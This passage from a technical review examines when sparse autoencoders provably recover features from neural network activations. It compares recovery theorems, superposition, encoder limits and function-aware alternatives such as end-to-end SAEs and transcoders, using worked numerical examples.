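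An attack on the network could also leave the SAE's set of active latents unchanged. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.19 along the mixture affects each neuron like a change of about 0.05 in its atom's coefficient, always against the correct label. Over 28 atoms this adds up to about 1.5, which is larger than the typical size of the score u·z that determines the label, about 1. If the neurons' strengths are near the guaranteed minimum, the same neurons stay active and only their values change. The SAE would then reconstruct the attacked activations about as well as ordinary ones, and an auditor looking for unusual latents would find none.

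### Wide layers and narrow layers

The network in the theorem nearly meets the usual assumptions of SAE recovery theorems. Few patterns are active at once, patterns of different atoms barely overlap, and nonlinearity leaves only a small part of the activations unexplained. But the network comes this close because it has d^(1+c₀) neurons for d atoms, so every atom can have neurons of its own.

In such a layer, reading the neurons directly may be enough. A researcher could discard the neurons that almost never respond, group the others by the direction of their weight vectors, and treat each group as one atom. The activations are already a sparse code, and an SAE would mostly merge neurons that represent the same atom.

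The layer in the theorem resembles an SAE's encoder more than it resembles the layers to which researchers apply SAEs. Each neuron in the layer, like each latent in the encoder, measures its input along one direction and compares the result with a threshold. Both use the formula ReLU(wᵢ·x − b), but x is the data for the neuron and a recorded activation for the latent. The theorem might therefore be more informative about how latents learn atoms than about what a network's activations contain, although an SAE trains without labels and on a different objective.

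Researchers use SAEs because they think that layers are in superposition, with more features than neurons. Such a layer can't give each feature its own neuron, as the theorem's network does for each atom. The theorem's extension to incoherent dictionaries doesn't cover this case either. It relaxes the requirement that atoms be perpendicular in the input, but giving every atom its own neuron still takes at least as many neurons as atoms.

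A layer with enough neurons for every feature may still have neurons that represent several features. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron in such a layer, and that noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can keep them there. An SAE may be useful in these layers even without superposition, but the theorem can't justify trusting it there because training did not produce the theorem's single-atom neurons.

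### Three features on two neurons

The three directions at 120° from the sparse coding example show the difference. This time, let them be the activation directions of three features in a layer with only two neurons:

h = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(−0.5, 0.87) + z₃(−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value depends on all three features, and the second's depends on two of them. If the first neuron has the value −0.5, either the second or the third feature could be present at full strength, and only the second neuron's value distinguishes the two cases. Neurons can't be grouped by atom here because each one depends on more than one feature. The readout from the sparse coding example, which is itself an SAE, still works whenever only one feature is active.

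A layer of single-feature neurons would have to drop one of the three. Suppose that each feature is present independently with probability p and then has the value 1. Dropping a feature costs an expected squared error of p. The shared arrangement makes errors only when features appear together. With the readout used earlier, the squared error is 0.5 for two features and 3 for all three, which gives an expected error of

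1.5p² + 1.5p³

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for the layer that drops a feature. Sharing is better until p reaches about 0.46. Shi and colleagues find the same trade-off for two features on one neuron, where the error is 2p² with sharing and p without it.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove a theorem that extends the comparison to many features. Their autoencoder compresses n features into q dimensions and applies an odd power, such as the cube, when reconstructing them. They measure how much the best possible weights can reduce the squared error compared with always outputting zero.

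With perpendicular directions, the reduction is of order pq. With overlapping directions and the cube, it is of order pq³ if there are more than q³ features and each is present with probability at most about 1/q³. In a layer with 10 dimensions, overlap therefore makes the reduction on the order of 100 times as large, ignoring constants. Without a nonlinear readout, overlap gives no such advantage.

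Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner compare the best possible weights, and their proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. When they optimised the weights numerically for 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, the gain at small p grew in proportion to p, as the theorem predicts. They also use power functions instead of the ReLU. Still, overlap does better in both calculations when features are rare and outnumber dimensions, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li prove the opposite arrangement for wide layers.

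### What the theorem contributes to the case for SAEs

A defender of the inference can reply that the theorem still shows training can create sparse, atom-based structure from random weights. This makes it more plausible that a trained network contains such structure before anyone fits an SAE to it. A narrow layer might also benefit from separating the atoms, since separation helps a network remove noise.

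The proof doesn't show how a narrow layer would obtain that benefit. It requires each atom to have at least one neuron whose random initialization clearly favours it. In a layer with a tenth as many neurons as atoms, where nearly every successful neuron holds one atom, at least about nine in ten atoms would have no such neuron. If the same mechanism operated there, the layer would fail to learn most atoms rather than give them overlapping directions. Some other mechanism would have to create the superposition that SAEs are meant to undo.

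Small trained networks show both outcomes. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of about 100 sparse features. When training minimised the squared error, the network applied ReLU to half of the features and dropped the rest.

When training minimised the fourth power of the error instead, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output moved to that other feature, so the network did use these shared patterns. Training can therefore produce a layer for which an SAE is useful, but in this experiment that depended on the loss. The wide-layer theorem can't be used to predict which losses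 will produce such a layer.

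## When does a sparse autoencoder provably recover a dictionary?

Recovery theorems for SAEs assume what the neuron-level theorems don't supply. They start from activations that are already sparse combinations of fixed directions, and none of them asks how a network came to produce such activations. In matrix form, the assumption is

X = HV

Each row of X is one recorded activation vector, each row of V is the direction of one feature, and each row of H is a code. A researcher sees only X. The n features may far outnumber the d dimensions, so these theorems cover superposition, which the wide-layer theorem leaves out.

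Recovery can still fail under this assumption. More than one dictionary might fit X, training might not find the right one, and the encoder might return the wrong codes even with the right dictionary. The theorems differ mainly in which of these failures they address.

### Identifiability up to splitting

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, gives the most detailed guarantee. They first define when the data determine the dictionary. The order of the features is arbitrary, and so is their length, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves the data unchanged. They also allow splitting. One dictionary might have a single direction for cats, while another has one for black cats and one for other cats, whose weighted sum points the same way. They call a dictionary identifiable if every other dictionary that reproduces the data X matches it up to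 order, length, splitting and a small error, so the identifiable dictionary is the smallest one.

They prove that such a dictionary exists under four conditions, with each code scaled to length 1:

- Each activation contains at most s features, and s stays constant as n grows.
- A feature's average coefficient, when the feature is present, does not shrink towards zero.
- The cosine similarity between any two feature directions goes to zero as n grows.
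- For any two features, the second is present in a share of the first one's occurrences that is well below 1/√n.

The proof shows that H has an approximate inverse, which means that suitable linear combinations of the recorded activations return the feature directions. A simple average shows why co-occurrence matters. Suppose there are 256 features with random directions, and each activation contains three of them, chosen at random, in equal amounts. Among the activations that contain feature A, any other given feature is present in only 2/255, or 0.8%. The other features therefore contribute little to the average of these activations, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with A. If a perpendicular feature B accompanied A half of the time, the average would shift towards B, and the cosine would fall to about 0.89.

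The co-occurrence limit, 1/√n, is 0.0625 for 256 features and 0.0039 for 65,536. In the larger dictionary, B must appear in far fewer than one in 256 of A's occurrences. Rare features that appear independently easily meet this condition, but a specific concept and a general one that includes it never do. For example, "short" starts with "s", so a feature for words starting with "s" is present every time a feature for "short" is. The theorem so excludes the kind of pair for which Barez and colleagues describe a latent failing to activate.

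The theorem also covers fewer cases of splitting than the definition does, because it compares only dictionaries that meet all four conditions. Directions for black cats and for other cats would probably be nearly parallel, which would violate the condition on cosine similarity. The theorem would then neither rule out the split dictionary nor prove it equivalent to the unsplit one.

### Training by activation frequency

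A latent that has learned exactly one feature is active as often as that feature occurs. Chen and colleagues therefore control how often each latent is active, so that it can learn a feature with a suitable frequency. Their SAE uses the same weight vector w to detect a feature and to reconstruct it, and it trains on the squared reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. A separate rule, rather than gradient descent, adjusts the offset b that sets a latent's threshold. The rule runs every 50 training steps by default. It lowers b if the latent was active more often than a target frequency p, and raises b if the latent was almost never active.

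Allen-Zhu and Li also set the threshold by a schedule instead of gradient descent, but their schedule depended on the smallest nonzero coefficient. Chen and colleagues' method, bias adaptation, needs only a target frequency. Since nobody knows how often a network's features occur, the practical version divides the latents into groups with different targets, for example ten targets spaced geometrically from 10% down to 0.1%.

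The targets don't have to be exact. For a feature with frequency f, the analysis allows target frequencies in the band

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f)

where ≲ leaves out logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues call this resonance. When the number of features exceeds the square of the number of dimensions, d·f is the smaller limit, and the band narrows as d falls.

### What the training theorem assumes

In earlier work, *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, Rangamani and colleagues (2018) studied autoencoders trained directly on sparse-coded data and showed that the gradient of the squared error nearly vanishes close to the true dictionary. Chen and colleagues prove a much stronger kind of result because they follow training from random weights. They show that, with high probability, every feature ends up with its own latent, whose cosine similarity to the feature goes to one as n grows. Training needs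 only a constant number of steps.

Theorem 6.1, which states this, requires more than the four conditions for identifiability. It also assumes that the dictionary's entries are independent draws from a normal distribution and that all features occur equally often, up to logarithmic factors. Finally, it assumes training in which the offset stays fixed, a smooth function replaces the ReLU, and each step rescales every weight vector to length 1.

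The most important assumption is that the output scale, a number that multiplies the SAE's entire output, goes to zero. The reconstruction then goes to zero too, so the theorem describes an autoencoder that reconstructs nothing. Because the reconstruction error is then just the activation, each latent moves towards a weighted sum of the activations on which it is active, unaffected by any other latent. The latents learn features because activations that share a feature reinforce one another in this sum, much as inputs do in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, but without labels.

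### How a random latent finds a feature

The proof needs many random latents so that every feature has one that starts with a larger inner product with it than with any other feature. With the theorem's scaling, the inner product of a random latent with any feature is a standard normal variable. The latent set aside for a feature starts with an inner product of about √(2 log(L/n)) with that feature, where L is the number of latents. Its inner products with all other features stay below about √(4 log n). The first value exceeds the second only if L is larger than n³.

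Because the dictionary is Gaussian, the inner products between a latent and the activations stay nearly Gaussian during the few steps of training. A fixed offset therefore makes the latent activate at a nearly fixed frequency, so the proof can represent bias adaptation without changing the bias.

The alignment then improves quickly. Let α be the cosine similarity between the latent and its feature. Without noise, and with unspecified constants set to 1, the proof's bound becomes

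1/α_new = 1 + (p/(f·d)) · 1/α_old

With 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features per activation, f is about 1.2%, and a typical random latent has an α of about 0.14. If p is 1%, the factor p/(f·d) is 0.018, and α rises to 0.89 after one step and 0.98 after two. If p is 50%, the factor is 0.89 and α stays at about 0.14, because the latent is active on so many unrelated activations that they outweigh the feature. This is why the resonance band has the limit d·f.

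### A million latents per feature

The width that the theorem requires is roughly

L ≥ n · (1/p)^(1/r²)

where r is a coefficient size that the feature reaches in a reasonable share of its occurrences. If a code of length 1 has s equal coefficients, r² is 1/s and the exponent is s. With three equal coefficients and a frequency of 1%, the bound is a million latents per feature, or 256 million for 256 features.

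A higher target frequency p would lower this number, but for three equal coefficients the theorem caps p at about n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The cap is 2.5% for 256 features and 0.06% for 65,536, so a target of 1% is allowed only for the smaller dictionary. At the cap, the required width is n³, which is 17 million latents for 256 features and about 280 trillion for 65,536.

For denser codes, the bound is too large to be useful. With 50 equal coefficients and p at 1%, it is 10^100 latents per feature. The bound is much smaller for features that often dominate an activation. If a feature's coefficient regularly exceeds 0.5, the exponent is below 4 whatever the value of s. But a code with Euclidean norm 1 can have at most three such coefficients, so this helps only the strongest features in each activation.

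Simulations needed far fewer latents than the theorem assumes. Chen and colleagues used at most about three per feature when they tested the effect of width, and four to eight in several other runs. They still found the predicted exponential growth in 1/r². They attribute the smaller number of latents to an interaction between latents that the proof removes. At a normal output scale, a latent that has learned a feature subtracts it from the remaining error, which removes the benefit of other latents learning it too. They leave a proof of this effect to future work. For now, the theorem doesn't cover the form of training used in the simulations, and its width is too large for anyone to train.

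At a million latents per feature, the theorem guarantees only that one of them aligns with the feature. The other 999,999 could be duplicates, mixtures or noise, so the theorem gives a researcher no reason to think that any particular latent in such an SAE represents a feature.

### Recovery in simulations

Because Chen and colleagues generate the synthetic data, they can count how many true features have a closely aligned latent. With 128 features and 512 latents, recovery was high over a wide range of target frequencies above f. With 65,536 features and about 262,000 latents, recovery was high only in a narrow band that moved with the number of dimensions, as the theory predicts.

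Another simulation varied co-occurrence for 256 features in 48 dimensions. The share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or 0.0625. This fits the identifiability condition, but a test at a single value of n can't show that the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A different experiment suggests that the threshold isn't a hard limit. The activations had 42 dimensions, and half of them contained 3 of 128 features while half contained 20. If the features in each activation were chosen at random, each feature was present in about 13% of the activations that contained any other given feature, well above the threshold of 8.8%. The grouped algorithm, with 8,192 latents, still recovered every feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Perhaps moderate co-occurrence spread evenly over all pairs does less harm than a few strongly linked pairs.

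Recovery in the same experiment depended heavily on the settings. A TopK SAE that kept 20 latents active recovered 98.4% of the features, but one that kept 30 active recovered only 24.2%. The grouped algorithm recovered only 3.9% when its target frequencies didn't cover the features' true frequency. Its advantage over TopK is that choosing a wide spread of targets is easier than choosing the right number of active latents.

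Recovery can also get worse when some features are much rarer than others. In a test with 384 features, half of them common and half rare, recovery with a single target frequency dropped once the rare features occurred less than about 0.3 times as often as the common ones. Using several groups of latents with different target frequencies still recovered a good part of the rare features at ratios below 0.1. Grouping gave no clear advantage when the features differed in coefficient size instead of frequency.

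### Consistency on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Real activations have no known dictionary, so Chen and colleagues tested whether retraining produces the same latents. They trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on the feed-forward block outputs of three layers in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their grouped method traded off reconstruction error against sparsity about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty.

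For one late layer, they trained SAEs from six random starts and compared all 15 pairs of runs. With the grouped method, an average of 0.37% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% for TopK. Almost all of these matches came from the tenth of latents with the highest peak activations, where the shares were 3.66% for the grouped method and 3.17% for TopK. The L1 penalty was more consistent than either method on most of the subsets of latents compared, but the grouped method beat it among the 30 or so latents with the highest peaks.

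Both numbers are low, which matters more than the difference between the methods. A share of 0.37% is about 240 latents. If two latents from different runs each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.975 with the same feature, their similarity to each other is at least 0.9, so they count as a match. If both runs had recovered every feature this accurately, the layer could contain no more than about 240 features. That is hard to believe of a language model's layer, so the SAEs probably missed most of its features or recovered them only roughly.

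The grouped method did better on absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. On a second language model, Gemma 2 2B, its absorption score was 0.0041, compared with 0.0158 for the best of six other SAEs (lower is better). This is encouraging, but the recovery theorem can't explain it, because absorption arises between general and specific concepts, which violate the theorem's co-occurrence condition.

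### When sparsity has to be extreme

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that SAEs "generally fail" to recover the features fully unless these are extremely sparse. An earlier preprint by the same four authors, *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), had already described the underlying model, its optimal solution and a proposed remedy, with a more hopeful emphasis. It presented extreme sparsity, a sparse activation function and enough latents as the necessary and sufficient conditions for success.

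Cui and colleagues study an SAE that has no offsets, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and minimises only the reconstruction error. Each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others. As S goes to 1, the true feature directions become an optimal set of weights if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. They prove that this optimum is unique when the number of latents equals the number of features.

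The limit is much stricter than ordinary sparsity. The proof relies on nonempty activations containing exactly one feature. With many features and an average of three present at a time, only 16% of nonempty activations contain exactly one. The average has to fall to about 0.1 for that share to reach 95%, and most activations are then empty.

Even then, a ReLU without an offset returns the exact code only if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so the ReLU cannot exactly recover more than 2d features. TopK avoids the restriction if it keeps only one latent.

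When several features are present, they interfere with one another. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes shrinking, where the SAE gives a feature too small a value, from vanishing, where it misses the feature. Both happened in the three-atom example, where the readout for the code (2, 1, 0) gave the first atom too small a value and missed the second.

The case that extreme sparsity is necessary is weaker. Cui and colleagues support it with a single counterexample, in which three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They use the code (1, 1, 0), but their encoder returns this code correctly. The encoder does fail as they report on the code (1, 1, 1), returning (1, 0, 0) because the second and third features cancel. But these two codes produce the same activation, so no method could tell from the activation which code produced it. One failure also shows only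 that recovery can fail without extreme sparsity, not that it always does.

The analysis of the loss is more informative. Training reduces an SAE's errors in reconstructing the activation, but researchers care about errors in the code, which overlapping directions can hide. For example, when three atoms 120° apart cancel, an SAE that misses all of them still reconstructs the activation perfectly.

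As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight to reconstruction errors on the activation coordinates that mix more features, and they report more interpretable latents as a result. Their condition for closing the gap completely is that the features become perpendicular after reweighting. Reweighting can narrow the gap, but it cannot meet this condition when there are more features than dimensions.

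### Perfect reconstruction without recovery

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also assume extreme sparsity, but they examine which other solutions also have a low loss. They show that the true dictionary brings an approximation of the loss close to zero, and that how close depends on how much the features overlap. This approximate loss is exactly zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each feature correctly on its own. If there are more latents than features, many different settings of the weights achieve this, and some of them recover no feature.

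An SAE can reconstruct its inputs exactly without recovering the features. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has three latents that read and write along (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). This SAE reproduces every combination of the features with non-negative coefficients, yet no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. An L1 penalty would count against this solution, because a single feature of size 1 produces latent values that add up to 1.41, whereas latents aligned with the features would give 1. A limit of one active latent would also count against it, but a limit of two would not, and nobody who trains an SAE on a language model knows the right limit in advance.

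Training can also stop at a worse solution. In an example by Tang and colleagues, an SAE has two latents for the same two features and can activate only one at a time. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the second is dead, meaning that it never responds. The loss is 1 instead of 0, but its gradient is zero, so training stops there. The loss also doesn't reveal that the latent mixes two features, because it would stay at exactly 1 throughout if the latent gradually turned towards one of them.

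Tang and colleagues trace absorption to similar stopping points, which arise when some concepts are special cases of others. As a remedy, they propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This adds information that reconstruction alone doesn't provide, but it can't help with features nobody has identified.

### Why the theorems disagree

| | *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | Cui and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
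|---|---|---|---|
| Features per activation | a constant number | almost never more than one | almost never more than one |
| What the proof examines | training from random weights | the best possible weights | all zero-loss weights, and points where training can stop |
| What counts as recovery | one aligned latent per feature | the exact code | latents that match the features |
| Number of latents | far more than features | at least one per feature; exactly one for uniqueness | at least one per feature |
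| Role of reconstruction | none, in the limit | the whole objective | the whole objective |

These results are compatible. Chen and colleagues guarantee one good latent per feature, so the many other latents could include mixed and dead ones like those of Tang and colleagues. Cui and colleagues' uniqueness result holds only when there are exactly as many latents as features, and the zero-loss solutions that recover nothing appear when there are more latents. Chen and colleagues' theorem is about directions, so an SAE could satisfy its conclusion and still return shrunken codes.

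The assumption that matters most is how many features each activation contains. Chen and colleagues can allow several features because they control how often latents are active and start with a very large number of them. None of the three recovery theorems covers the common case, in which an SAE of ordinary width is trained with an L1 penalty and each activation contains dozens of features.

### Wrong codes from the right dictionary

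Even if training has found the true dictionary, the encoder must still identify which features are present in each activation. It does this in a single pass, without the search that classical sparse coding uses.

For the three atoms at 120°, the code (2, 1, 0) produces the activation (1.5, 0.87). Other codes produce the same activation, because adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves it unchanged, but (2, 1, 0) is the only non-negative one with fewer than three nonzero entries. Searching for the non-negative code that reconstructs the activation with the smallest L1 penalty recovers (2, 1, 0) exactly. The readout skips this search and misses the second atom, even though the latent for that atom has the correct direction.

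A better choice of encoder weights wouldn't solve this. The first latent would have to be active for every mixture of the first atom with one of the others, and these mixtures fill a 240° sector of the plane. A ReLU unit is active only on one side of a straight line, which covers at most 180° of that sector. So no encoder of this form with one latent per atom can return the right code for every mixture of two atoms. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., 2024) proves more generally that such encoders are insufficient for accurate sparse inference, even where it is possible.

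Amortised inference uses one learned function for all inputs instead of a separate search for each. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) propose a method that balances the limitations of amortised inference against the computation needed to optimise each code separately.

An SAE's codes can be wrong even if its reconstruction is exact and its dictionary correct, as *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* points out. The paper also derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can then be coded as either (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1.41), so two SAEs with this dictionary could both reconstruct it perfectly while one uses the first two features and the other uses only the third. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*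 treats consistent codes as a separate requirement because a consistent dictionary doesn't ensure them.

If the largest overlap between two directions is μ, a classical result guarantees that any code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries is sparser than every other code for the same activation. For 16,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound puts μ at 0.03 or more, so the guarantee covers at most 16 features at a time. Random directions have a largest overlap of about 0.2, which reduces this to about three. Most codes remain the unique sparsest ones well beyond this worst-case limit. But the TopK SAEs that Chen and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5-1.5B kept between 50 and 600 latents active, far more than a guarantee based only on overlap can cover.

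## Does it matter that the network learns to predict and the autoencoder to reconstruct?

The recovery theorems for SAEs are about whether an SAE finds the directions that make up the activations, not whether later layers use them to produce the network's output. In the neuron-level theorem, a neuron learns an atom because the atom helps to predict the label. An SAE keeps a direction if this reduces squared error enough to justify using a latent for it. That depends on how large the feature is and how often it occurs, so an SAE can keep features that the network ignores and miss ones that determine its output.

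### What the reconstruction loss keeps

Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1, perpendicular to all other features, and appears in an activation with size a. The best value c for its latent minimises

(a − c)² + 2λc

where c can't be negative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the dictionaries that are optimal under this loss. It is the L1 loss from before, with the price written as 2λ to keep the result simple. As before, the penalty makes the latent value too small, here by λ. If a is smaller than λ, the loss rises as soon as c leaves zero. The best value is therefore

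c = max(a − λ, 0)

Suppose λ = 0.3 and a layer has two such features. Feature A has size 1, but no later layer uses it. Feature B has size 0.3 and determines the network's answer. The rule gives A a latent value of 0.7 and B a value of 0. If a researcher replaced the activations with this reconstruction, the network would lose the feature that determines its answer while keeping most of one it doesn't use.

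Keeping a feature of size a lowers the loss by (a − λ)² each time it occurs, so a feature that occurs in a share f of activations lowers the average loss by f(a − λ)². With λ = 0.3, a feature of size 0.5 that occurs in 5% of activations lowers it by 0.002, about four times as much as a feature of size 1 that occurs in 0.1% of them. When latents are scarce, using one for the frequent feature therefore lowers the loss more, regardless of how either feature affects the network's output.

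Other sparsity rules also select features by size. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs whose loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, regardless of its value. For an isolated feature of size a, keeping the latent active lowers this loss if a² is larger than λ. With λ = 0.09, the cutoff is again a size of 0.3, but features above it no longer shrink. TopK keeps the largest latents.

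The cutoff changes when features overlap. If two features with cosine similarity ρ are both present and both keep their latents, each latent value falls short of the true size by λ/(1 + ρ). With λ = 0.3, the shortfall is 0.2 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.6 for ρ = −0.5. A feature of size 0.5 would therefore keep its latent next to a large feature pointing in a similar direction, but lose it next to one pointing away.

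An SAE can also represent a small feature as part of a latent for a combination of features. Dorrell proves that adding latents to an optimal dictionary can't lower the loss once the error on every activation has length λ or less. When B appears alone, the error is 0.3, which is just within this limit. When A and B appear together, the reconstruction is off by 0.3 along each, so the total error is 0.42, which exceeds the limit. An extra latent along (1, 0.3) would lower the loss on this activation from 0.60 to 0.54. But its cosine similarity with A is 0.96, so a researcher would probably mistake it for a variant of A.

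Dorrell's results describe ideal codes and don't account for the limits of a one-pass encoder, but they seem to fit real SAEs on familiar data. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, against a condition that relates the directions of optimal latents to when they are active. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents violated it. Violations appeared when the SAE processed code or French and German text. Passing this test doesn't prove that an SAE is optimal, but it makes the loss a reasonable guide to what the SAE keeps.

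### Two networks with the same activations

A more general argument doesn't depend on λ or on the type of SAE. Write the network as

f(x) = g(h(x))

where h(x) is the activation vector at one layer and g stands for all later layers. Standard SAE training uses only the recorded values of h. Now take two networks with the same layers up to h but different later layers. In one, g reads feature A. In the other, it reads feature B.

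Both networks produce the same activations on every input, so an SAE has the same loss on either one. Training with the same random start and data order therefore gives the same SAE for both. Its latents can't match the features of both networks, because the networks use different features. Activations alone are therefore not enough to identify which directions a network uses, and more data, a wider SAE or a better optimiser would not help.

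A researcher can easily make such pairs by freezing the lower layers of a trained network and retraining the upper ones on a different task. An SAE fitted to the last frozen layer before the retraining fits it equally well afterwards.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study scores that rank latents by how closely their values follow a network's behaviour. They prove that even activations and outputs together can leave the effect of an intervention undetermined. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values are equal throughout the recorded data. A later layer that reads only the first neuron gives the same outputs on this data as one that reads only the second, so no statistic of the data can distinguish them. But raising only the first neuron's value changes the output only if the later layer reads that neuron.

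The proof requires an intervention that moves the activations in a direction in which the data never vary. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, typical steering interventions lay almost entirely outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. But they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven activation vectors can vary in at most ten directions. Millions of activations could vary in every direction, and one could then learn much more from the outputs about what the later layers use. The argument from identical activations would still apply to an SAE trained without those outputs.

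### When size does follow use

Training could still make important features large. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, a feature's size matches its effect on the output by design. The output weights are fixed at 1, so an atom's contribution to the output is the sum of the entries in its activation pattern. An SAE that keeps the largest patterns therefore also keeps those with the largest effects, at least when the patterns cover similar numbers of neurons.

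The match is looser if the output weights can vary. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and threshold by 0.1 and its output weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the neuron's activation a tenth as large. A feature of size 1 shrinks to 0.1, and an SAE with λ = 0.3 drops it.

A penalty on squared weights removes some of this freedom. For a given product of the two lengths, the penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming weight vector and its output weight have equal length. If this product is four times as large in one neuron as in another, the first neuron's incoming weights are twice as large, and so is its response to the same input before the threshold. With ordinary weight decay, a neuron's importance therefore has some influence on the size of its response. This calculation covers single ReLU neurons and doesn't show how closely size matches importance in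 a deep network.

In language models, a latent's effect on the activations doesn't perfectly match its effect on the prediction. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Zeroing the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues selected the example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

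### Dense mixtures

Gradient descent adds dense mixtures to Allen-Zhu and Li's network because they correlate with the label. These mixtures are an extreme case of something small having a large effect. The argument below is an inference from their theorem and the selection rule, since Allen-Zhu and Li do not study SAEs.

On ordinary inputs, the mixture changes a neuron's response far less than an atom does. An SAE would keep such a small contribution only if its sparsity penalty were so weak that it hardly enforced sparsity, so an SAE could represent every atom accurately and still leave out the mixture.

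Adversarial training changes the network's weights only slightly, so the activations on ordinary inputs should be nearly the same before and after, and so should the SAEs fitted to them. Yet only the adversarially trained network withstands small attacks. Here the networks differ in the layer that produces the activations rather than in later ones, but the SAE again gives almost no information about the difference that makes one of them robust.

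### Methods that bring function back in

Several methods add information about what the network does with its activations.

| Method | What goes in | What training tries to match | What it can reflect beyond the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | activations h | h | nothing |
| End-to-end SAE | h | the network's final output | all later layers |
| Transcoder | the input of one block | the output of that block | that block |
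| Gradient-aware SAE | h and gradients | h, with gradients guiding the choice of latents | later layers, close to the current activation |
| Parameter decomposition | the network's weights and example inputs | the weights and the output | the layers being decomposed |

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the frozen later layers on it. They then minimise

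KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

where y is the model's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction from the reconstruction, and φ is the price of sparsity. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Feature A now earns nothing, because removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. Feature B earns a latent if its effect on the prediction outweighs the price.

This objective doesn't determine which direction the latent should write. If the later layers depend only on the sum of two neurons' activations, the reconstructions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same prediction, even if the network only ever produces one of them. An end-to-end SAE might also reach the right answer through a computation the original network doesn't use.

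Braun and colleagues therefore tested a variant that also penalises squared differences between the original and new activations at all later layers. They compared three SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 small:

| SAE | Active latents per activation | Latents in use | Increase in language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

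The purely end-to-end SAE reached the same loss as the standard one with fewer than half as many active latents. But it reproduced the later activations much less accurately, and its features were not robust to a change of random seed. Its advantage could therefore come partly from shortcuts.

The variant is better evidence about what the standard SAE represents unnecessarily. With little more than half as many active latents, it matched the later activations in the last layers about as well as the standard SAE did. This suggests that many of the standard SAE's latents represent parts of the activation that matter little to the rest of the network. Braun and colleagues also found a direction with little functional importance that the standard SAE reproduced faithfully and the variant did not.

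The added penalty again measures squared error, so large features with no effect on the prediction can regain some of their advantage. Training either end-to-end version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a standard SAE, although giving the standard SAE more data or latents did not noticeably close the performance gap.

This approach doesn't require the L1 penalty. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* uses the KL loss with TopK, so that end-to-end and standard SAEs can have exactly the same number of active latents. Neither the L1 nor the TopK version would reveal a dense mixture unless training included attacked inputs, because the mixture has almost no effect on the output for ordinary inputs.

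### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of one component, typically a feed-forward block, from that component's input. Tang and colleagues write SAEs and transcoders as the same optimisation problem, except that an SAE's target is its input and a transcoder's target is the component's output.

The selection rule then applies to a feature's size in the target. Suppose the block's output doesn't depend on feature A, but the block multiplies B by five and writes it along a separate direction. A contributes nothing to the target, so representing it would not reduce the transcoder's error. B contributes 1.5 and, with λ = 0.3, keeps a latent value of 1.2, whereas the standard SAE kept A and dropped B.

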